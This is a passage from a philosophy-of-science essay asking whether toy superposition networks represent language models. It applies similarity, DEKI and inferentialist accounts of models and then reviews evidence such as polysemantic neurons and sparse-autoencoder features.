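| Everything except the target's extra traits | θ, ρ, α, β | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| How-possibly modelling | θ, α | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Mechanisms only | ρ, β, δ | 1/7 | 1/7 |

The transformer layer usually gets the higher similarity score, but this does not show that the toy network is a model of it, because the result depends on how one fills in the imagined network, and no observation could show which version is right. If one takes the synthetic input literally as the imagined network's activations, that network's features are independent and equally frequent. The two networks then share three traits, while three belong only to the toy network and five only to the imagined one. With equal weights, the imagined network scores 3/11, slightly above the transformer layer's 3/12.

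A second copy of the toy network, such as those Wu and Mossing trained for their replication, scores higher than either of these targets. A copy with the same equations and the same kind of data shares every listed trait of the original, so it scores 1 under all four settings. Yet nobody thinks the original networks are models of Wu and Mossing's copies.

A model's target can't be whatever the model resembles most. In Weisberg's account, the modeller's construal picks out the target, and he treats choosing the list of traits as equivalent to choosing the target. His similarity measure applies only after that choice. Given a list and a goal, it shows how well a toy network fits a transformer layer, but not whether the toy network is about transformer layers.

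The same is true of Giere's version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that once representation depends on a user who proposes a similarity, the user's intentions alone make the model a representation. Similarity then serves either to describe the style of the representation or to set a standard for its accuracy.

### Symmetry and endless resemblance

*Representation and Similarity* (Poznic 2015) reviews several standard objections, made by the philosopher Mauricio Suárez, to explaining representation by similarity. One is that similarity has the wrong logic. As usually understood, similarity runs in both directions, and everything is similar to itself. But Velázquez's portrait of Pope Innocent X represents the pope, while the pope doesn't represent the portrait and the portrait doesn't represent itself.

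One reply is that similarity need not be symmetric. Tversky's subjects judged North Korea more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Weisberg's measure allows for this if the model's extra traits and the target's have different weights. If the target's extra traits don't count at all, the toy network's similarity to the transformer layer is 3/6. When the layer is the model and the toy network is the target, the score is 3/9, because the layer has six extra traits.

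This reply doesn't go far enough, because a score of 3/9 still makes the transformer layer somewhat similar to the toy network, and nobody uses language models to represent toy networks. The toy network's similarity to itself also remains 1. In Giere's version, the user sets the direction of representation by deciding to learn about the language model from the toy network.

A second objection is that likeness can be accidental. Velázquez's portrait of Pope Innocent X doesn't represent everyone who happens to look like him. Likewise, the toy networks resemble electrons on a sphere but aren't models of electrons, as they would be if similarity were sufficient for representation.

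The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the more general worry that any two things resemble each other in some respect. Given a green square, a red square and a red circle, no pair is obviously the most similar. The same problem arises with the linear toy network, the ReLU output network and a transformer layer. The two toy networks share a task and synthetic data, while the ReLU output network and the transformer layer share a nonlinearity, so which pair is more similar depends on what one is asking about.

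W. V. O. Quine used arguments of this kind to conclude that mature sciences do without similarity. Weisberg agrees that no measure of similarity is independent of context, but he keeps similarity and puts the context into the list of traits and their weights. This is a good answer to Goodman if one only wants to compare a model with a chosen target, but it again leaves the choice of target to the modeller.

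Poznic concludes that Suárez's arguments may well show that similarity is not sufficient for representation, but they do not show that it is unnecessary. A model might represent a target only if the two are similar in relevant respects and to a certain degree. Suárez objects that scientific representations are often numerically inexact. Newtonian mechanics, for example, gets the motions of the planets slightly wrong. Poznic replies that similarity comes in degrees and that a Newtonian model can be accurate enough for some purposes.

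His reply works for small errors but is harder to apply to large ones. Suppose that language models turned out to have no superposition, and that superposition was the respect in which the toy network had to resemble them. If representation required similarity, the toy network would not represent language models, even inaccurately. It seems better to say, with Giere, that researchers had proposed a similarity and were wrong about it. Otherwise a model that lacked the relevant similarity could not misrepresent its target, because it would not represent that target at all.

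The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that similarity accounts treat every idealization as a misrepresentation, although idealizations can help scientists learn. In the toy networks' basic set-up, for example, features occur independently, which makes superposition easier to study but lowers the network's score for similarity to the transformer layer. A researcher can set α and β to zero so that the toy network's own traits don't lower the score, but the score still won't reflect what researchers learn from the simplification.

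The toy networks largely avoid a common objection to similarity accounts. Many scientific models are mathematical, and it is puzzling how an equation, which has no length or duration, could resemble a pendulum, which has both. Weisberg answers that scientists interpret part of the equation as standing for a period, which lets them say that the model has one. The toy networks don't need this defence because, like language models, they are trained networks that run on computers, so they can literally have a ReLU or more features than dimensions.

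### When superposition counts as shared

The worked example assumed that the toy network and the transformer layer both encode features in superposition, and counted this as one shared trait. Khosrowi (2018), in *Getting Serious about Shared Features*, argues that Weisberg's account doesn't make clear what sharing a trait involves. He considers three possibilities and finds problems with all of them.

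The first is *identity*, which counts a trait as shared only if it is exactly the same in the model and the target. Hardly any model meets this standard for quantities. But superposition can also be treated as a yes-or-no property, which makes identity easy to satisfy. A layer with 10,000 dimensions and 10,001 encoded features is in superposition, and so is a toy network with two dimensions and five features. This shared trait is little evidence that one is a useful guide to the other.

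One could define the trait more narrowly, perhaps as encoding features in antipodal pairs, but this would exclude other arrangements that might be just as informative. Khosrowi describes the same dilemma for vague qualitative properties in general. Defining them broadly lets in matches that teach scientists nothing, but narrowing the definition excludes matches that could help them.

The second possibility is *sufficient closeness*, which requires a number and a tolerance. For superposition, a natural choice is the number of features a layer encodes per dimension. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) derives this number from Elhage and colleagues' dimensions per feature and uses it as a baseline, but notes that they didn't intend dimensions per feature as a general measure of superposition.

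Guo and colleagues instead use a *participation ratio* of the lengths of the features' directions to estimate how many features a toy network encodes. If r features have directions of equal length and the others have length zero, the ratio is r. The network is in superposition if r is larger than m, and it encodes every feature if r equals n. The ratio accounts for partly encoded features, but calculating it requires a direction for every feature, and researchers don't have these for a language model.

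Even with a good count, the tolerance would be a problem, because the score depends on it. Suppose the toy network encodes two features per dimension and the transformer layer encodes eight. If the tolerance is a factor of ten, the trait is shared and the score remains 3/12. If it is a factor of two, "two features per dimension" belongs only to the toy network and "eight features per dimension" only to the layer, and the score drops to 2/13.

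Khosrowi contrasts engineers who test a scale model of an aeroplane in a wind tunnel with economists who simulate financial markets. The engineers understand flight well enough to say how close the model's shape must be to the real one. The economists have no theory of how accurately they must set their agents' learning speeds, and finding out would require some of the understanding they hope to get from the simulation. Language models are more like markets in this respect, because researchers don't know how closely the toy model's number of features per dimension must match a language model's before its other results become reliable guides.

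A close match in one trait may also be useless if another trait is far off. In a market simulation, giving the agents exactly the right learning speed may not help if their attitudes to risk are implausible. Similarly, a toy network might encode as many features per dimension as a transformer layer, but at a very different sparsity. It could then be a poor guide to how often the layer's features interfere.

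The third possibility is *sufficient similarity*, on which the two networks share superposition if it works in much the same way in both. For instance, the benefit of encoding another feature might compete with interference in each network, even though the networks differ in task and size. Khosrowi thinks this reading often suits mechanisms and other qualitative traits. But it uses similarity to explain shared traits, which is a problem for Weisberg because he set out to explain similarity itself in terms of shared traits.

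Khosrowi therefore proposes using different relations for different kinds of trait. He adds *isomorphism*, a one-to-one match between the parts of two structures that preserves the relations among them. "Stores features in superposition" then turns into at least four claims that need separate evidence:

- Both networks encode more features than they have dimensions (identity).
- They encode a similar number of features per dimension (sufficient closeness).
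- The same kind of competition between benefit and interference produces superposition in both (sufficient similarity).
- Groups of features are arranged in the same shapes, such as pentagons (isomorphism).

The first claim can be true while the other three are false. Judging the claims separately seems more useful than any overall similarity score, because it shows which results someone could safely carry over from the toy model. For instance, evidence for the first claim alone wouldn't justify expecting pentagons in a language model.

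### Parker's objections

In the symposium Weisberg was replying to, the philosopher Wendy Parker objected, among other things, that sharing a property is all or nothing, while similarity comes in degrees. Her example is the scale model of San Francisco Bay and its Froude number, which relates the speed of flowing water to gravity and the size of the flow. It sounds odd to say that the model and the bay share the property of having a Froude number within 0.1 of the bay's, and more natural to say that their Froude numbers are similar.

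Weisberg replies that traits can be ranges. Even "0.100" is a range, because it covers every value that rounds to it. He argues that similarity needs parts that are simply shared or not shared, because Goodman and Quine had demanded an analysis of similarity that doesn't assume similarity. Ranges resolve the complaint about wording, since two networks can share a trait such as "between two and ten features per dimension". But somebody still has to choose the limits, which is the problem Khosrowi raises.

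Parker also asks whether the measure is meant to explain why successful models succeed, what relation generally holds between models and targets, or what lies behind scientists' judgements of similarity. Weisberg says it addresses all three. In the toy example, it is best at explaining judgements of similarity, because it shows how two researchers could agree on the facts and disagree about the model. It is worst at explaining success, because nobody has shown that toy results are more likely to hold in a language model at a score of 0.5 than at 0.25.

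She also raises a dilemma about how-possibly modelling, which gives mechanisms no weight. If the list of traits contains no mechanisms, they don't need a weight of zero. If it does contain some, not everything on the list matters, although Weisberg had said that it does. Weisberg answers that the target determines what is on the list, while the kind of modelling determines the weights. The table of traits works this way. A researcher who first asks whether superposition is possible can later ask how it arises, keeping the same target and list and changing only the weights.

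Parker's last objection is that scientists may not be able to weight traits separately. Suppose a model predicts some quantity well only because it overestimates one contributing factor and underestimates another. Whether each error matters then depends on the other. Weisberg had assumed independent weights to keep the measure manageable. For the twelve traits used to compare the toy network with the transformer layer, a modeller needs twelve weights if they are independent, but 2¹² = 4,096 if every combination can have its own. Weisberg replies that in Parker's example, the accurate prediction should get a high weight and the factors behind it should get lower ones. Where several traits matter together, he suggests combining them into one.

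The toy networks seem to need such a combination. Sparse features and superposition are separate entries in the table, but the toy networks are interesting largely because sparsity leads to superposition. A transformer layer could have both for unrelated reasons and still get the full score for them. A better trait would be "superposition that increases as features become sparser". A researcher could test for it only by comparing layers, or features within a layer, that differ in sparsity.

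## The DEKI account applied to the toy network

Similarity accounts compare a model with a target that somebody has already chosen. Roman Frigg and James Nguyen's DEKI account explains every step from an object to a claim about a target, and it doesn't require the object to resemble the target. The letters stand for denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. Frigg and Nguyen took most of these ideas from work on art by Goodman and the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and added the key.

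### An economy made of water pipes

Frigg and Nguyen's *The turn of the valve* (2017) explains the account with the Phillips-Newlyn machine, a system of tanks, pipes and valves that water flows through. Records show that the central bank of Guatemala bought one, but not what the bank did with it, so the paper's story about it is partly imaginary. The story is set in 1953. The American company Wrigley's has announced that it will stop buying Guatemalan chicle gum, and the bank's economists want to know how a fall in exports would affect the economy. They adjust the machine to current conditions, let it settle and close the valve marked "exports". The flow marked "income" falls, the water in the tank marked "surplus balances" rises, and the graph marked "interest rates" falls.

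Water pipes become a model of an economy only when somebody interprets them that way. In DEKI, an *interpretation* pairs selected properties of the object one-to-one with properties from the subject under study. It pairs quantities with quantities and includes a rule for converting their values. For example, if a litre in one tank stands for a trillion pounds of foreign-owned balances, three litres stand for three trillion. A model M is an object O together with an interpretation I:

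M = ⟨O, I⟩

Changing the interpretation gives a different model. If the tanks stood for schools and universities and the water for students, the same machine would model an education system. Users can also extend an interpretation. The machine often leaked onto the floor, and at some point economists began to treat the leak as money flowing into the black economy.

For a model to represent a target, four conditions have to hold:

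- The model *denotes* the target. The economists can make the machine denote the Guatemalan economy by borrowing the reference of the words "Guatemalan economy".
- The model *exemplifies* some properties, which means that it has them and that the context makes them stand out. A paint card is rectangular as well as red, but in a paint shop it exemplifies only the red. The machine exemplifies the fall in income but not the working of its pump, which has no counterpart in the economy.
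- A *key* turns the exemplified properties into properties that the target might have. The machine had a known margin of error, so Frigg and Nguyen presume that the economists would turn an exact interest rate into a range of 4% either side of it. A rate of 5% on the machine would become a range from 4.8% to 5.2%.
- The user *imputes* at least one of the resulting properties to the target, for instance by claiming that Guatemala's interest rate will settle in that range.

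The machine contains no money, so it can't literally have a falling income. But it has a falling flow of water, which the interpretation pairs with income, so on the DEKI account, the machine has a falling income under that interpretation. The target may lack a property imputed to it. If Guatemala's interest rate goes up instead, the machine misrepresents the economy.

### Subject matter without a target

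Goodman pointed out that a phrase like "picture of a unicorn" is misleading because it seems to relate a picture to a unicorn. There are no unicorns, so the phrase can only describe the kind of picture. Frigg and Nguyen make the same distinction for models. A *Z-representation* is a kind of representation, classified by its subject matter Z, whereas a *representation of* a Z denotes an actual Z. A model's interpretation determines what kind of representation it is, and denotation determines its target, if it has one.

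Either can occur without the other. Maxwell's ether model is an ether-representation, but it isn't a representation of the ether, because the ether doesn't exist. *Scientific Representation* (Nguyen and Frigg 2022) gives an example in the other direction. Police in Chicago use epidemic models to study crime, so those models are epidemic-representations that denote crime.

A model can therefore have a subject without having a target. Phillips wrote that he built his machine to help economics students who, like him, weren't expert mathematicians. The machine was an economy-representation before anyone used it to study a particular economy.

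The toy network could have the same status. If researchers interpret its parts as parts of a language model, it is a language-model-representation, even if they never use it to draw conclusions about an actual one. This is compatible with Luczak's view that toy models can serve important purposes without representing anything, as long as "anything" means a target. It also accommodates the imagined disentangled network, which researchers can use to interpret the input even though they can't make the toy network denote it. Weisberg's construal has no such separate stage, because its assignment already connects parts of the model to parts of a target.

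### What the object is

The phrase "toy model" could refer to at least three objects, which don't all have the same properties. The ReLU output network with five features and two dimensions is an example of this ambiguity.

One candidate is the equation x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). But the equation holds for any weights, including those that give two features a dimension each and drop the other three. The features form a pentagon only for particular values of W, which the equation doesn't specify.

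Another candidate is one particular set of trained weights, consisting of ten numbers in W and five biases. A feature's dimensionality depends only on W, so these weights have the property of giving each feature 2/5 of a dimension. The weights alone don't show that training leads to this arrangement, since a researcher could have set them by hand.

The third candidate is the whole program, including the synthetic data, the loss and the training procedure. Only the program has the property that training produces antipodal pairs at one sparsity and a pentagon at another. This makes it the best choice for most of the 2022 results, which concern the conditions under which superposition arises. The weights alone are enough for the claim that a plane has room for five features.

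The water machine has physical flows, but nothing inside the computer that stores the weights has five arms 72 degrees apart. Nguyen and Frigg allow for models that aren't material objects, which they say can be viewed either as imaginary objects, comparable to Sherlock Holmes, or as mathematical structures. The second view suits the weights well, because the columns of W have exact angles between them in the mathematical sense. DEKI works with either view.

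### What the parts stand for

Part of the interpretation is trivial. When the object and the subject are the same kind of thing, DEKI lets users pair a property with itself, as when the bow of a model ship stands for a ship's bow. A ReLU in the toy network can likewise stand for a ReLU.

The inputs are more like the water. An input of 0.7 is a random number, and it becomes a feature present with strength 0.7 only because researchers read it that way. They haven't said what a strength of 0.7 would amount to in a language model. Frigg and Nguyen's definition requires a rule for converting values, so the interpretation is incomplete for any result that depends on exact strengths. The pentagon's dimensionality depends only on W, so it is unaffected.

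The two hidden dimensions could stand for a whole layer or for one plane inside a much larger layer. The second reading is more plausible, because language models have far wider layers and because pentagons in the larger toy networks take up one plane each. But it assumes that features outside the plane don't interfere with the five inside it. Training produced this separation in the larger toy networks, while in the small network it follows from the researcher's choice to use only two dimensions.

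### What the toy network denotes

According to DEKI, the people who use a model determine what it denotes. Sartori (2026) points out in *Representation and Artefactualism* that they can do so simply by stipulation. The target can be a single system or a type, as when a model of methane denotes all methane molecules. So the toy network could denote one layer of one language model, or all transformers.

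Elhage and colleagues' phrase "real neural networks" can name the toy network's target, as "Guatemalan economy" names the machine's, but it is much less definite. Without the word "real", it would include the toy network too.

Later users of the toy network can choose a different target from the original one, just as the Guatemalan economists could use a machine that Phillips hadn't built for Guatemala. If one researcher uses the network to reason about a language model and another uses it to reason about image classifiers, the same object is used in two representations, and one can be accurate even if the other isn't.

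Under DEKI, parts of a model can also denote parts of the target, but they don't have to. The machine's tank for foreign-owned balances denotes those balances. In the pentagon network, however, the five features are interchangeable, so the third input doesn't denote a specific feature, such as one for French or floppy ears. The network can therefore support claims about how groups of features are arranged, but not about any particular feature.

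### Which properties it exemplifies

Every trained toy network has many properties that nobody cares about, such as the angle at which its pentagon is turned. The network has these properties but doesn't exemplify them.

Exemplification also requires that people can discover the property. A drawing is enough in two dimensions, but nobody can draw the arrows of a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues needed their formula for dimensionality to find the shapes there. Without a measure like this, the larger networks would still have had pentagons but would not have exemplified them.

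Sartori adds that what stands out depends partly on how an object presents its properties and on what people are good at noticing. In an example he takes from Elgin, reports about a space shuttle contained evidence that it might explode, but readers could hardly find it among so much other data. The pentagon, by contrast, is easy to see and pleasing to look at, so it may have received more attention than its importance for language models deserves.

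### Three keys for one pentagon

Suppose that a researcher has made the pentagon network denote one layer of a language model. The network exemplifies five features that share a plane, each with a dimensionality of 2/5. What this implies about the layer depends on the key:

| Key | Claim about the layer | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the number over unchanged | Every feature has a dimensionality of 2/5 | Features with other dimensionalities |
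| Carry over only that features share dimensions | The layer encodes more features than it has dimensions | No more features than dimensions |
| Carry over a tendency | Features that are independent, equally important and suitably sparse tend to form pentagons | Features that meet the conditions but regularly form something else |

The first key yields a bold claim. The dimensionalities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions, so a layer with 10,000 dimensions would have room for at most 10,000/(2/5) = 25,000 features with dimensionality 2/5. A reliable count of 80,000 would refute the claim, even if nobody had measured any angles. One could soften the key by allowing a margin of 4% either side, as with the interest rate, but the resulting range of 0.384 to 0.416 would still exclude the square antiprism's 3/8. Unlike the machine, the toy network also has no known margin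 of error. The first key doesn't account for the toy experiments' finding that the fraction changes with sparsity, so it could only be reasonable for a layer whose features were all about as sparse as those in the pentagon network.

The second key needs careful wording. If "share dimensions" meant only that each feature has a dimensionality below 1, the claim would be almost trivial, because trained directions are rarely at exact right angles. Even two arrows of length 1 with an overlap of 0.01 each have a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 0.0001), or about 0.9999. The claim that the layer encodes more features than it has dimensions is more substantial, but it is easier to confirm than to refute. Researchers can confirm it by finding enough features, but to refute it they need good reason to think that they haven't missed any. The claim also doesn't depend on the pentagon, because a toy network with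 antipodal pairs would support it equally well.

The third key produces a conditional claim, which can be true of a layer without any pentagons. Features in language models are seldom independent or equally important, so observing them as they occur may never test the claim. A researcher could instead add invented words to the training text, making them independent, equally frequent and equally useful for prediction, then look for pentagons. If none appeared, a defender of the claim might answer that other features had disturbed the arrangement. The claim is testable only if its defender specifies beforehand which disturbances would excuse the absence of pentagons.

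Nguyen and Frigg describe a type of key that suits such claims, the *limit key*. They imagine a stunt planner who wants to know how fast a car must go to jump across a half-open Tower Bridge, and who calculates the answer for a sphere in a vacuum. Let M(r) be a model of the jump with air resistance r, so that M(0) is the jump in a vacuum. The planner can use M(0) if the sphere's path in M(r) gets ever closer to its path in M(0) as r approaches zero, and if the real air resistance is small. The key fails if the limit is *singular*, for example if some quantity is 1 for any nonzero resistance and 2 for zero resistance.

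For the pentagon, r could measure how much rarer one feature is than the other four. The 2022 experiments suggest that the limit is well behaved but useful only over a narrow range of r, since the pentagon breaks up once that feature is about two and a half times rarer than the others. Feature frequencies in a language model vary far more than that.

A language model also differs from the toy network in ways other than frequency. Correlations between features, differences in importance and the training task would each need their own limits. The stunt planner has a similar problem, because real cars aren't spheres, and nobody can check every such limit mathematically. But the planner can rely on long experience with forces and moving objects. Interpretability researchers have no comparable knowledge of what happens to a pentagon as a network becomes more like a language model.

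### Can a toy model be accurate?

The second and third keys yield weaker claims than the first, but the toy network can still be accurate under them if Nguyen's argument in *It's Not a Game* (2020) is right. He argues that toy models seem puzzling only to people who believe that an accurate model must be similar to its target. Without that belief, a very simple model can be as accurate as a complex one, though it gives up precision for generality. An idealized model may distort its target's properties without misrepresenting them, because a user who interprets the model properly doesn't impute the distortions to the target. Frigg and Nguyen similarly argue, in reply to Elgin, that one can hold models to a standard of truth without reading them literally.

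Schelling's chessboard is one of Nguyen's examples. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, quotes Nguyen's conclusion that a city whose residents have weak racial preferences has "a susceptibility toward global segregation". Segregation is inevitable on the board, but the city is only susceptible to it, and the claim about the city is also less specific. Sartori (2026), in *Smugglers of reference*, explains that Nguyen treats a predator-prey model in the same way. In the model, killing some of both species always raises the proportion of prey, while the claim about actual fish is that fishing makes this proportion more susceptible to rising.

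The second key makes the pentagon result less specific, and the third turns it into a tendency. So on Nguyen's view, the toy network could accurately represent a language model that has no pentagons. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses toy networks merely for being unrealistic, but it doesn't show that the weaker claim is true or that it explains anything. A layer could have a tendency to form pentagons and still have polysemantic neurons for some other reason.

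Sullivan applies Nguyen's argument to machine learning networks that scientists use to study the world, such as one that learned to recognize skin cancer from photographs. Researchers had resized the photographs to 299 by 299 pixels, and critics worried that such distortions could stop the network from representing real moles. Sullivan answers with another of Nguyen's examples, a photograph of Barack Obama with inverted colours. It supports the same conclusions about him as a normal photograph, as long as the viewer knows to invert the colours back. In her view, the resized images need only a similar conversion. She says that such models represent by licensing true conclusions. This is stricter than DEKI, under which a model that leads to false conclusions still represents its target.

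For the skin-cancer network, Sullivan expects the conversion to take two steps. An interpretability method first translates the weights into understandable features, and a second function connects these features to moles. The toy superposition networks don't need the first step, because the experimenters chose the features, but the language model needs it before any of the three keys can be tested. Sullivan points out that interpretability methods are themselves idealized models, so if researchers look for pentagons in a language model and find none, the method could have missed them. She also accepts that the right conversion may be unknown.

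### Choosing the key afterwards

A critic might object that if anything can serve as a key, no result could count against a model. Suppose researchers measured a layer and found that every feature had a dimensionality of 1/8. Features in the pentagon network have a dimensionality of 2/5, so its defender could introduce a key that multiplies dimensionalities by 5/16. Since 2/5 × 5/16 = 1/8, the toy network would then be perfectly accurate.

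Frigg and Nguyen answer a similar worry about the choice of objects and interpretations by saying that free choices, "once made, are highly constraining", and the same can be true of keys. Under the new key, antipodal pairs in a toy network would imply features with a dimensionality of 5/32, and triangles would imply 5/24. If researchers then looked at layers with sparser or denser features and didn't find these values, they would have reason to doubt the key.

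This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the defender could restrict the key to pentagons, and DEKI has no rule against that. It also has no rule about when to choose the key, and Frigg and Nguyen explicitly allow a user to start from the target's properties and work backwards to a model. DEKI explains what someone claims when they use a model in a certain way, even if the claim is contrived.

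The objection fails instead because the rescue achieves nothing. Sartori describes Frigg and Nguyen's distinction between two ways a conclusion can be correct. It is *derivationally* correct if the user has correctly followed the model's interpretation and key, and *factually* correct if the target has the attributed property. The claim that features have a dimensionality of 1/8 would be correct in both ways, but all the evidence for it would come from the researchers' measurements of the layer, and none from the toy network.

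A good key has independent support. Nguyen and Frigg's main example is the method that the engineer William Froude developed in the nineteenth century for ship models. Froude divided a ship's resistance into friction and the resistance from making waves. He dragged planks with different surfaces through a tank, and from the results obtained a formula for friction. An engineer can measure a model ship's total resistance, subtract the friction and get the resistance from waves, R_W. Two further rules connect the model to the ship:

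V_model / V_ship = √(L_model / L_ship)

R_W,ship = (Δ_ship / Δ_model) × R_W,model

V is speed, L is length and Δ is the amount of water displaced. For a model at a hundredth of full size, the square root of the length ratio is 1/10, so a ship at 20 knots corresponds to a model at 2 knots. The ship is a hundred times as long, wide and deep, so it displaces a million times as much water, and the engineer multiplies the model's wave resistance by a million. The engineer then adds the ship's friction, calculated with the formula from the plank experiments.

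This key looks more arbitrary than multiplying by 5/16, but Froude supported it with experiments and observations, and engineers can apply it to ships not yet built. Researchers could support a key for the toy network in a similar way if they fixed it using some layers and then correctly predicted the dimensionalities in others. Until then, someone who starts with the first key, finds no features at 2/5 and switches to the second has replaced a false claim with a weaker one, and the original representation was still inaccurate.

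### Representation without denotation

DEKI makes denotation a condition of representing a target. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in their essay *Scientific Representation*, think this gets the order of explanation wrong. As *inferentialists*, they explain representation by the conclusions that people can draw from a model. On their account, a model represents a target if and only if it leads to scientifically justified conclusions that answer questions about the target. Someone who says that part of a model denotes something is then just endorsing certain conclusions about that thing.

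They list five things that scientists have to secure before such a conclusion is justified. Their main example is a pair of equations for predators and prey, which ecologists have applied to lynxes and rabbits in nineteenth-century Canada:

- *Relevance*: the model, as interpreted, can answer the questions that guide the research.
- *Characterization*: the interpretation of the model's parts is scientifically plausible. Some ecologists objected that one term lets the rabbits multiply without limit.
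- *Measurement*: where the answer depends on numbers, scientists have obtained them properly. Ecologists used the Hudson's Bay Company's records of pelts.
- *Derivation*: the result really follows from the model.
- *No defeaters*: no known fact refutes the conclusion or undermines the step from model to target.

The list is useful for the toy network whether or not one accepts the account. Relevance and derivation are easy to establish for the pentagon, but measurement isn't, because in 2022 nobody knew how to estimate the sparsity of a language model's features. Correlations between real features are a likely defeater for the first key, but not for the second. Khalifa and colleagues thus provide a way to tell whether a conclusion is justified, which DEKI lacks. They say little about models without targets, which they leave for later work.

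Sartori's *Smugglers of reference*, a reply to their essay, argues that the five requirements already depend on denotation. Scientists can't judge whether a model is relevant to a target, or even recognize that it is idealized, unless they have already connected the two, since a model is idealized only in comparison with something. Khalifa and colleagues had anticipated the charge that they were smuggling denotation in. They answer that scientists pick out the target with ordinary words, and that reference by words is different from denotation by a model. The two sides differ little here, because for denotation DEKI requires little more than borrowing the reference of those words.

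Sartori's examples are a stronger objection. People can draw justified conclusions from a hammer about nails, the hands that hold it and the society that made it, but the hammer isn't a scientific model of all these things. Similarly, researchers can learn from a trained toy network how well their software works, but nobody regards the network as a model of the software. Khalifa and colleagues could reply that such conclusions aren't relevant to the research. But someone might want to know about the software, as when a replication provides evidence against a bug in the original code, and the toy network still wouldn't be a model of it.

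Sartori also argues that we can call something a representation without thinking its conclusions are justified. Cosmologists worked on the steady-state model, which describes an expanding universe without a Big Bang, for almost twenty years before observations counted against it. It was a model of the universe even though they didn't yet have the evidence to justify its predictions.

The early use of toy networks was similar. Suppose someone in 2022 had used the pentagon network and the first key to conclude that the features of a language model had a dimensionality of 2/5. The conclusion would have been unjustified. If no other conclusion about the language model was justified either, then the toy network didn't represent it on Khalifa and colleagues' account. On the DEKI account, the toy network did represent the language model, though perhaps wrongly. The DEKI account gives the better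 answer, because only examining the language model could have shown whether the conclusion was true.

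## Which toy results have been found in language models

Since 2022, researchers have looked inside language models for several of the toy results. Each search tests a *transfer claim*, the claim that a result found in a toy network also holds, in some form, in a language model. Some have held up much better than others, and in nearly every test researchers had to assume something about what a language model's features are.

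### Polysemantic neurons

Elhage and colleagues offered the first evidence, four observations about polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, transformers and other existing networks. The toy networks fit all four, although two of the observations fit only given guesses about sparsity. The fit supports superposition as the cause of these observations only if other causes are unlikely, and later work has made other causes look more likely.

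Neurons can become polysemantic by chance, even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and co-authors on such networks. Training starts from random weights, which sometimes leave two features closest to the same neuron. Noise, or a penalty that favours sparse activations, can then keep both features there. As a rough illustration, if 100 features each settle at random on one of 1,000 neurons, about five of the 4,950 pairs of features would share a neuron, since each pair has a one in a thousand chance of doing so.

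Another cause of polysemantic neurons is the loss that language models minimize, cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) imagine a language model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The text has four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together, and a different token follows each one. If the neuron responds only to A, the model can predict perfectly after A, but after B, C or D it can do no better than give three tokens a probability of ⅓ each, so the loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always gives two tokens a probability of ½ each, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. This isn't superposition, because the neuron's activation doesn't distinguish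 A from B.

Bricken and colleagues also trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, but the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable. The 2022 toy networks minimize squared error, which need not favor polysemantic neurons, so they did not reveal this problem. The result also undercut the 2022 hope that the neurons of a network without superposition could be used as its true features. By 2023, Bricken and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the toy networks, no longer believed that changes in architecture could give a language model only single-feature neurons.

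It is also hard to measure how polysemantic a neuron is. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compares the most active 30% of neurons in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, across the classes of several datasets. In a dataset of film reviews sorted into two classes, the classes shared more than 60% of these neurons, whereas two random selections would share 30% on average. But both classes consist of English-language film reviews, so a neuron that responds to film reviews would be among the most active for both without being polysemantic.

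*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies another confound. A neuron may seem to respond to several concepts because the inputs that activate it all contain the same word. This affects Elhage and colleagues' example of the token "die", whose meaning depends on the language. A neuron that responds to "die" in several languages looks polysemantic if we sort its inputs by meaning, but it may only detect the token.

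Polysemantic neurons clearly occur in language models, as they do in the toy model, but Shi and colleagues say nobody has measured how much superposition contributes to them compared with other causes. They also found no direct test of the prediction that mixture-of-experts networks have less superposition, even though such networks are now common.

### More features than dimensions

Counting features would be a better test of superposition, but it requires finding them first. Bricken and colleagues tried to find them in a very small language model, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They recorded the neurons' activations at 8 billion points in text and trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct those activations.

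In a toy network, known features go in and a shorter list of activations comes out. The autoencoder works in the opposite direction. It starts with a list of activations x and looks for a way to write it as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of the autoencoder's unit i, fᵢ(x) is that unit's activity, b is a constant, and only a few units are active at once. The equation has the same form as the middle layer of the toy network, so the method assumes that each feature has a single direction and that features are sparse.

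The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 units, and Bricken and colleagues most closely studied one with 4,096. Of its units, 168 were never active in 100 million examples and another 292 were active less than once in a million. That leaves 3,636 units, about seven times the number of neurons.

One unit responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which the unit is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron responds so specifically to Arabic script. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the unit's direction has appreciable components along 27 neurons. Setting the unit to zero made the language model worse at predicting Arabic script, so the model's predictions depend on what the unit detects.

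To check that this unit wasn't exceptional, one of the team scored samples from units and neurons for interpretability, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median for the units was 12, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. When the team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the language model's predictions got worse by only 21% as much as when they removed the layer's contribution. An autoencoder with 131,072 units reduced this to 5.5%.

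Patterns in the text might explain these results without any contribution from the language model. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the language model's weights at random and trained another autoencoder on the result. Many of its units responded to single tokens, and the team could make little sense of most of the others. They also trained a second language model from a different random start. The median correlation between an original unit and the most similar unit from the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

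### Do the autoencoders find a network's own features?

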